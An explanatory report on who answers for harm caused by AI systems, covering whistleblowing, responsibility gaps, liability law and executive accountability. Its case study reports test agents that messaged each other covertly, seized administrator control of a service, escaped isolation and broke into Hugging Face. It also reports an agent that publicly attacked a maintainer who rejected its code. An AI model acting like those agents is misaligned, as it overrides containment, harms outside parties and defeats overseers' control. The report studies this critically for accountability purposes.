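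Resigning is a sacrifice, so it is good evidence that the person means what they say. Robinson's former job also gave him detailed knowledge of how OpenAI described its risks to the public. But an investigator cannot use computer logs to confirm that a culture is broken. They could much more easily check a specific claim, such as "On 3 June, a manager removed this result from the system card." People who resign in protest are also not a representative sample of staff, and those who stay often own shares that give them a reason to keep quiet.

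### False and selective reports

An employee can be honest and still be wrong. An engineer who sees that a filter is off may not know that another team is blocking the same requests. Other employees may exaggerate because of a grudge or a job offer from a competitor.

Suppose a company commits a serious violation in one year out of ten. Someone reports a violation in 64% of the years when there is one, and someone makes a mistaken report in 20% of the other years. After a report, the probability of a real violation is:

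(0.1 × 0.64) ÷ (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.26

The report more than doubles the probability of a violation, but it is still probably mistaken. A regulator should therefore investigate but not yet impose a penalty. A year without reports would lower the probability of a violation only from 10% to about 5%, so it is weak evidence of compliance.

Few employees can be certain they are right before an investigation, so lawmakers need to protect more than just those whose reports prove true. The EU directive protects anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, and requires penalties for those who knowingly report something false. Baker and colleagues favour programmes with a narrow scope and confidential reports. This approach limits the damage from a false accusation and keeps attackers from learning details of a weak safeguard, but it also lets the recipient suppress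 a true report.

Technical records can help sort true reports from false ones. Random checks would probably miss a single job that ran without safeguards, but an engineer who remembers the date can tell an investigator which log to check. A log can also clear a company of a false accusation, provided the company committed to it before the accusation and could not change it afterwards.

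## Why does responsibility get lost among many parties?

Even when logs and witnesses show what happened inside an AI company, it may be unclear who should answer for it. Saeri and colleagues distinguish three ways of being responsible for a risk: being able to reduce it, having a duty to reduce it, and being the party whose failure to act lets the harm happen. A driver who runs a red light is responsible in all three ways. In AI development, the person who sees a danger, the person whose job is to prevent it and the person who could switch the system off may work in different teams or companies.

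### Four ways to lose track of responsibility

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that each can often truthfully say it would have gone ahead without them. Thompson argued that officials are still personally responsible for what they contribute. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computers. Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers had left errors in its software, the manufacturer had removed the hardware safety locks of earlier models, and hospital staff had grown used to the machine's frequent error messages.

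The problem of many hands arises when several people share control, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody may be in control of a machine that learns. People can usually predict what an ordinary tool will do, so it is fair to blame its maker or user for the harm it causes. A machine that keeps learning may develop rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. A researcher interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has spent six months learning from new data. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a milder case of unpredictability. An AI agent from Anthropic was given the task of running a vending machine at a profit at the *Wall Street Journal*, but it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

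Sometimes people blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but could control only the last few seconds of a risk that others had designed.

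Organisations in a supply chain can also see little beyond their direct suppliers and customers, as the researchers Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh pointed out in 2023. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a small company, which builds it on a frontier developer's model. If the assistant cancels an urgent appointment, the hospital can question the company, but the company can't inspect the model. The developer may not even know that a hospital is using its model.

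AI supply chains are long. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model developers and used AI to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appeared. The map omits private deals, so even researchers trying to trace the whole chain can see only part of it. The EU's AI Act divides duties among companies that supply models, companies that build systems on them and organisations that use those systems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the differences in what each of these groups knows, and that requiring suppliers to disclose more does not fully solve the problem.

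### The 2026 framework of AI unaccountability

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements leave nobody able to answer for what an AI system does, however hard people try. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability" and set out to list the conditions that produce it. Most research instead treats unaccountability as an obstacle that better standards or audits could remove.

They searched a research database in March 2026, narrowed 472 results to 14 relevant papers, and followed those papers' references and citations. They ended up with 15 papers to analyse in detail. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven worked in law, and seven studied or managed AI's effects on society. From this work, the researchers identified 20 conditions and sorted them into three groups.

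| Group | Where the problem lies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Roles, organisations and laws | Many teams share a task, the law is unclear, or the actor is one that nobody can sue or fine |
| Technological | The AI system itself | Nobody can trace a result to its cause, or the system acts faster than people can check it |
| Normative | Beliefs, habits and incentives | Companies shift blame to users, describe AI as impossible to govern, or put speed ahead of accountability |

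The framework adds conditions missing from the older lists of barriers. One is that people who build AI may never have heard of the standards that apply to them, a problem that writing another standard would not solve. This condition came up in 20 interview passages but in none of the 15 papers. Another is nominal responsibility, in which the person formally in charge has no power to intervene.

Nguyen and colleagues also found eight ways in which one group of conditions contributes to another. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand, which makes it harder to oversee. Fixing the technology alone would therefore leave much of the problem in place, because some companies benefit from the confusion.

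The researchers tested the framework on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side.

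The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions in this case, but that number doesn't measure how serious the gap was. Two of the 20 are whether the AI is a legal person and whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and the answer to both would be no for any current AI system. They also chose OpenClaw partly because it is unusually autonomous.

The phrase "regardless of effort" means that accountability is impossible while the arrangement stays as it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people could change most of these arrangements. For example, a company can put a named person in charge, and a rule requiring agents' operators to register could have identified the operator behind the attack. Only a few conditions are permanent, such as an AI system's inability to feel remorse, and the remedy for those is to hold a human or an organisation accountable instead.

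### An impossibility theorem for people and AI agents

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that once AI agents become autonomous enough, there is no fair way to divide responsibility. The model covers groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a doctor might correct a diagnostic model, which passes its output to a treatment model, which then sends recommendations back to the doctor.

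Tibebu and Shemtaga require any division of responsibility to follow four rules, or axioms:

1. Only those who helped cause the outcome can receive a share.
2. Nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given the outcome in advance, knowing what they knew and did.
3. At least one participant must receive more than a trivial share.
4. The shares must add up to 100%.

They measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *Λ* be the lowest result among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. By the second rule, nobody's share can exceed that figure either. If the loop has *n* members, the shares therefore add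 up to at most:

*n* × (1 − *Λ*)

This total falls below 100% when *Λ* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If *Λ* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 10% that belongs to nobody. In the paper's invented examples, a medical system scores 0.175 and a financial trading system scores 0.621, so both fall below the threshold.

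According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, audits and oversight boards can't close the gap while the agents' autonomy stays the same, because they don't change what anyone could have foreseen. Making the agents more predictable or breaking the loop could close it. Their 3,000 simulations matched the theorem, but this only confirms that the formulas are consistent with one another. Nobody has yet measured the autonomy of real systems in this way.

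A critic would most likely reject the second rule. Suppose the owner of a dam skips an inspection, knowing that this creates a 5% chance of collapse. If the dam collapses, the rule limits the owner's responsibility to 5%. Most people would hold the owner fully responsible for taking the risk.

It is also doubtful that outcomes are unforeseeable just because actions are unpredictable. Anyone can predict that some of 1,000 drunk drivers will crash, even without predicting their every move. Likewise, a company may have good reason to expect that an AI agent will try to escape from a test, even if the company has no idea how.

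The first rule is also a problem, because the theorem concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect. An executive who launched the system from outside the loop would receive no share of responsibility, although in a real company that executive is an obvious person to question. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that people can always divide responsibility into individual shares, but it does not show that nobody can answer for the harm.

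### Philosophers who deny the gap

Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. As Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise the debate, Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a genuine problem, because existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates such a gap and emphasises a forward-looking form of responsibility, in which people correct what went wrong. On this view, someone can have a duty to explain an accident, repair the damage and prevent another one without having controlled everything the machine did.

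The vending machine supports their case. An earlier version of the agent had already lost money in Anthropic's office by offering employees steep discounts. Anthropic could have predicted more bad business decisions, though not the live fish, and it could certainly pay for the console.

Those who believe the gap is real can reply that payment covers only one part of responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. A company could compensate every victim of an accident without the public ever learning why it happened. John Danaher argues that people want to punish somebody for serious harm, and that AI may leave no suitable target. If so, they may blame the nearest operator instead, as Elish fears.

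The deniers have their strongest case when an organisation knowingly chose to run a risky system. The remaining problem is practical, because outsiders still have to find out who in the organisation knew about the risk and who made the choice.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of this problem. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced their safeguards so the results would reflect their full ability. The models ran as agents that should have had no contact with one another or with the open internet. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. The timeline below draws mainly on the technical report OpenAI published in August and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

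| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training began leaving one another messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI took it offline | Leaders of the response, who did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
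| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Staff running the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and contained the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the attack | OpenAI's management and Hugging Face |
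| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published reports | The public, which learned of the warnings in May and June |

On 17 July, still unaware that its agents were responsible for the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Each company held part of the evidence, and neither could work out the full chain of events alone.

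### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the attack. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May could have alerted more people, although OpenAI has not made clear whom the team told. On 27 June, responders connected the activity to a particular hacking test and saw that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. If they had stopped the test then, the company might have found the underlying problem before the agents crashed the service.

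The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It had removed the access it knew about and blocked some of the routes the agents had used, but agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI wrote that "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", without identifying who approved the restart.

Much of this failure happened because responsibility was spread across many people. Staff in May and June knew about the messages, while the leaders of the July response had more authority but did not understand what the messages meant. Someone with both the information and the authority might have kept the tests switched off.

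Matthias's responsibility gap explains much less. OpenAI knew before the restart that agents had broken through its internal controls, so it could have foreseen some kind of escape, though probably nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI called the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

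Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. On-call engineers see many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and the staff on duty in June may have had good reason to think this was one of them. Blaming only them would make them a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions about how to isolate the agents and which safeguards to leave out. When OpenAI later ran its usual review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. Switching off a model's refusals may be necessary to measure its full hacking ability, but monitoring the model would not have interfered with that measurement.

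The agents can also become scapegoats. OpenAI describes them as a "swarm" that took dangerous actions "that no human directed". This description is accurate but incomplete, because people built the agents, gave them the task and restarted the test. The other companies whose services the agents used contributed less. JFrog, which made the internal service's software, and Hugging Face both had previously unknown security flaws, but neither chose to run the test.

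### Who can impose consequences

The table shows where each party stood. An entry of "not established" means that the public evidence does not settle the matter.

| Party | What it knew before the attack | Could it have stopped the test? | What it can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Some saw warnings in May and June | On-call staff could at least have recommended it | Give evidence or object internally |
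| OpenAI management | That agents had broken into an internal service | Yes | Change testing, discipline staff |
| Board safety committee | Not established | Not established, since its clearest power is over releases | Question management, require safeguards |
| Hugging Face | Nothing about the test | No, it could only protect its own systems | Sue, or end its dealings with OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood Research | Not established. OpenAI engaged them after the attack | No | Publish criticism |
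| California | Not established | Not without a court order | Ask a court for penalties and an order |
| US federal agencies | Not established | Not established | Demand documents, seek court orders or bring charges |
| European Union | Not established | Only if the AI Act covers such tests | Fine OpenAI, if the Act applies |

Hugging Face was the first to make the attack public and also reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI disclosed its own role within a day of discovering it, but the earlier warnings took longer to emerge. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported them only when the technical report appeared in late August. That report mainly covers technical lessons, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents.

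OpenAI gave the outside evaluators, METR and Redwood, a similarly limited task, which was to assess the models' behaviour. Their findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Even an excellent assessment of why agents cheat on a test may not explain why managers restarted it.

The board committee's role is the largest gap in the public account. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls, but those briefings came after the attack. If management had told the committee about the earlier escapes, the committee should explain why it did not act. Otherwise, the committee had little chance to use whatever power it had over testing.

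Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, even though Hugging Face, as the victim, might seem the party most likely to demand consequences. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and had given it special access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence. The thanks may have been sincere, but a victim that does business with the company that harmed it has reasons to avoid a dispute. The public therefore can't rely on victims alone to establish who was at fault.

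State officials have pressed harder. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, Sabin reports. California opened an investigation in September and soon issued its own subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November. Its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were, Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) adds that the attorney general blames a lack of safeguards for the attack. The state still has to prove these allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to reveal who approved the restart.

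The Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission have also demanded information from OpenAI, but neither consumer law nor the AI Act clearly covers an internal test. Constantin notes that the EU's reporting rules may not apply to the model that caused most of the damage. Several authorities are therefore investigating parts of the same event, and each could reasonably leave it to another to find out who approved the restart.

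### Robodebt

Governments can lose track of responsibility even with technology much simpler than AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged people's income over a year and often produced false welfare debts for those with irregular work. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy, while the Department of Human Services made the payments and ran the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that this use of averaging would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out this advice. As at OpenAI, insiders had noticed the problem well before it caused harm, but the warning did not reach everyone who needed it.

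A royal commission into the scheme found in 2023 that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding and said he had relied on his department's advice. Ministers do depend on officials for legal advice, but this defence moves responsibility to officials, who could in turn say that ministers wanted the savings.

Contractors had a narrower view of the scheme. Private debt collectors pursued people for debts but had no say in how the department calculated them. The consulting firm PwC had a better chance to find the problem, because Human Services hired it to review the scheme. The department paid for a final report that PwC never delivered.

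Outside checks also failed. Tribunal members hearing welfare appeals repeatedly ruled against the averaging method. The department did not appeal, so those rulings never led to a public decision that would have guided other cases. Meanwhile, recipients had to find old payslips to disprove debts the government had never properly established.

In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Several had already left, and the service had no power to punish them.

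## How can someone be made to answer for harm?

The law can assign responsibility for an AI system before anything goes wrong, or courts can decide who pays after harm occurs. If a rule had required one named manager to approve the restart of OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026, nobody would need a lawsuit to find out who approved it. But naming a manager doesn't compensate people who are harmed, whereas a lawsuit can.

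| Method | Who answers | To whom | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Anyone who was careless | The injured party, in court | Carelessness, damage and a causal link between them |
| Strict liability for products | Mainly the manufacturer | The injured party, in court | A defect, damage and a causal link |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | The injured party, in court | Damage and a causal link to the activity |
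| Consumer-protection suit | The company | A public authority, in court | Usually that the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly |
| Certification by executives | The officers who sign | Regulators and prosecutors | For a crime, that the officer knew the statement was false |
| Senior manager's duty | A manager named in advance | The regulator | That the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |

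Under strict liability, even a careful company has to pay for harm it causes. The strictest version applies to activities such as blasting with explosives, which stay dangerous however carefully people do them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would add developing and releasing frontier models to these activities. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously.

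Joint liability governs how several liable companies share the damages. Under "joint and several" liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover the others' shares. A legislature can combine this rule with either fault or strict liability.

### Who pays for a $10 million loss?

Suppose a frontier developer builds an AI agent. A second company, the adapter, trains it to manage refrigerated warehouses and removes the prompt for a person to confirm large changes. A third company, the operator, runs the agent in a warehouse where a wholesaler stores medicines. The agent, told to cut electricity costs, switches off the cooling one night. The operator's staff ignore an alarm, and medicines worth $10 million spoil. The developer's tests had shown that the agent sometimes ignores safety limits to save money, but the developer had not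 warned its customers.

A court that knew all this might assign 50% of the blame to the adapter, 30% to the operator and 20% to the developer. The adapter, however, is a small company that can pay only $1 million.

Under fault liability, the wholesaler must prove that each company was careless. The ignored alarm is easy to prove, but the evidence against the developer is in the developer's own files. If the wholesaler proves that all three were careless and each company owes only its own share, it collects $2 million from the developer, $3 million from the operator and $1 million of the $5 million the adapter owes. If it can't prove the developer's carelessness, the court might divide the whole loss between the adapter and the operator in a ratio of five to three. The operator would then pay $3.75 million, and the wholesaler would recover less than half its loss.

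Suppose instead that the law makes the developer strictly liable for a defective agent. The wholesaler no longer needs to find out what the developer knew. It has to show that the agent was unsafe and that this spoiled the medicines. If it does, the developer owes the full $10 million, even if its testing was excellent. The developer would probably reply that the agent it sold asked for confirmation, and that the defect arose when the adapter removed that step.

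If all three companies are at fault and jointly liable, the wholesaler can collect the whole $10 million from the developer. The developer recovers $3 million from the operator and $1 million from the adapter, so it ends up paying $6 million.

| Rule | Developer pays | Adapter pays | Operator pays | Wholesaler loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, separate shares, all three cases proved | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
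| Fault, separate shares, no proof against the developer | $0 | $1 million | $3.75 million | $5.25 million |
| Strict liability for the developer alone | $10 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault, joint liability, all three cases proved | $6 million | $1 million | $3 million | $0 |

Somebody has to bear the $4 million that the adapter can't pay. Joint liability puts it on the developer, which may seem unfair because the developer then pays three times its share of the blame. But the developer chose to do business with the adapter and could have insisted that it buy insurance, whereas the wholesaler may never have heard of the adapter.

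### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes both strict and joint liability. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

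Several companies can be liable for the same defect. They include the maker of the finished product, the maker of a defective component, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer. In the warehouse example, the adapter could be liable as a manufacturer, and so could the developer if its model was defective.

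Victims must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows is likely but that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove. Victims do not have to explain how an AI model works internally to benefit from this rule. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

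The wholesaler would still get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. The directive excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work. A patient who became ill after taking the spoiled medicine could claim, but the wholesaler would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

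ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The new directive excludes financial losses, so it would not shift those losses to the company that sold the agent.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Hugging Face would therefore have had trouble using these rules against OpenAI, both because Hugging Face is a company and because the main model that attacked it was not on sale.

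Another defence applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might argue that nobody yet knows how to find every dangerous behaviour in a frontier model. But the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the two. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

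The directive works through national laws, some of which are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria had a draft but no government bill in parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria passes a law, victims there cannot normally rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the wholesaler. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in national courts. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Both companies and individuals could have used these rules. The Future of Life Institute criticised the proposal for relying on fault at all, because victims would still struggle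 to get evidence about general-purpose AI.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Hugging Face break-in revived the debate, and that the parties supporting the Commission's president split over it in October 2026. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

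The AI Act lets authorities fine developers, but a fine does not compensate victims. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of parliament see a gap here because the public and European businesses lack full protection when large companies' experiments cause harm. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman of OpenAI has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

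### Liability proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal liability law written for AI, so claimants mostly rely on state law. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The warehouse agent's decision to switch off the cooling looks like such an action, so the wholesaler might be able to sue the developer without proving carelessness. Much will depend on the final wording, for example whether an action still counts as unintended if the developer's tests had revealed the danger. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text when they released their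 outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI and let the federal government, states and private claimants sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield might persuade companies to disclose more, but it could also leave victims unable to sue even when they know more about what went wrong.

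Courts could also develop the law without new legislation. The Institute for Law and AI told Congress that existing liability law will handle some AI harms well. But it warned that courts may be slow because they can rule only on the cases before them, and that the law may sometimes penalise the wrong party or leave victims uncompensated.

### What claimants against OpenAI must show

The burden of proof in pending lawsuits against OpenAI depends heavily on who is suing. According to Tech Policy Press, state attorneys general accuse the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states on policy.

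To win a consumer-protection case, a state generally has to show that a company's statements or practices were likely to mislead people about something important. In many states it doesn't have to prove that a particular child was injured as a result. The best evidence would therefore come from comparing OpenAI's public statements with what its staff knew at the time.

Private claimants have to connect the product to a particular injury. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. Their claims against OpenAI included defective design, failure to warn users and negligence. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it,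 and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

California law gives claimants two ways to prove that a design is defective. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, the family does not have to show that a safer chatbot was possible, but they still have to prove causation, which is especially difficult when a death may have several causes.

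A claimant may also have to convince the court that a chatbot is a product, rather than a service or a form of speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, to proceed. The judge treated its app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never made a final ruling on whether the design was defective.

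California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in raises a different issue, since no customer was using the models. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, so the alerts in May and June could be important evidence.

### Contracts that pass losses down the chain

A company can use a contract to limit what it owes its customers. It can also use one to make them pay claims that other people bring against it, an arrangement called an indemnity. Suppose the warehouse operator had to accept an indemnity to get access to the agent. Under joint liability, the developer would pay the wholesaler $10 million and then demand all of it from the operator. After recovering $1 million from the adapter, the operator would bear $9 million of the loss, although it deserved only 30% of the blame. The developer would end up paying nothing and have little financial reason to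 fix the agent.

Such terms are reasonable if the customer controls the risk. The operator is best placed to ensure that its staff respond to alarms, but it can't retrain the model, and a small company may have no power to negotiate. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would therefore void indemnities in the developer's favour and exempt independent companies further down the chain from liability under the bill. It would not help in the warehouse example because it covers only harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a major disruption of infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage.

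The EU directive forbids contract terms that limit what a company owes an injured person. It largely leaves companies free to divide the cost among themselves, and expressly lets a larger manufacturer agree not to recover that cost from a small software maker. These rules protect the victim but don't ensure that the company that caused the defect pays.

### What insurance can add

Insurance makes it more likely that a liable company can pay, and it can reward safety before an accident happens. Suppose an agent without a confirmation step has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, so an insurer would expect to pay $200,000 a year. If adding the step cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected payout would fall to $50,000, and the insurer could offer an annual discount of up to $150,000 to operators that used the step.

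The calculation depends on knowing the probabilities, and insurers have little data on autonomous agents. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments decide such requests quickly and require frontier developers bidding for public contracts to have explicit cover for AI risks. A company would then at least know before an accident whether it was covered.

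Even the largest developers may have too little insurance. The *Financial Times* also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. Either amount would easily cover the warehouse accident, but not a disaster costing billions.

### Executives who must sign for the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made individual executives answer for their companies' accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must sign every annual and quarterly report, certifying that they have reviewed it, that as far as they know it is not misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Officers who knowingly certify a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

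The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Act, but more often changed their reported profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. The study can't isolate the effect of the signatures, because the Act changed many rules at once and executives had just watched Enron collapse. Hirtle (2006) found that the share prices of large US banks rose when their chief executives first certified their accounts in 2002, which suggests investors found the signatures informative.

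Convicting a chief executive can still be difficult. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first to stand trial under the Act's criminal provision. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. Prosecutors who must prove what an executive knew may find that subordinates kept the worst details out of writing.

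An AI version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could require a chief executive to certify that the company had followed its safety framework and disclosed every serious incident. The executive would then have a reason to ask staff for evidence before signing. But experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that a company could get around the rule by weakening its framework and then truthfully certifying that it had complied.

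### Senior managers of UK banks

Since 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to divide important responsibilities among named people and record them in writing. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had put the burden of proof on the managers, but the government removed this before the regime began.

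In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's two main financial regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator and may have wanted to seem cooperative.

One banking case involved a supply chain much like those in AI. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and the failures that followed locked many of them out. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly supervised the supplier that built and ran the platform. It was not enough for him to rely on the supplier's assurances. An AI developer's head of safety could have a similar duty to check what contractors and other teams report.

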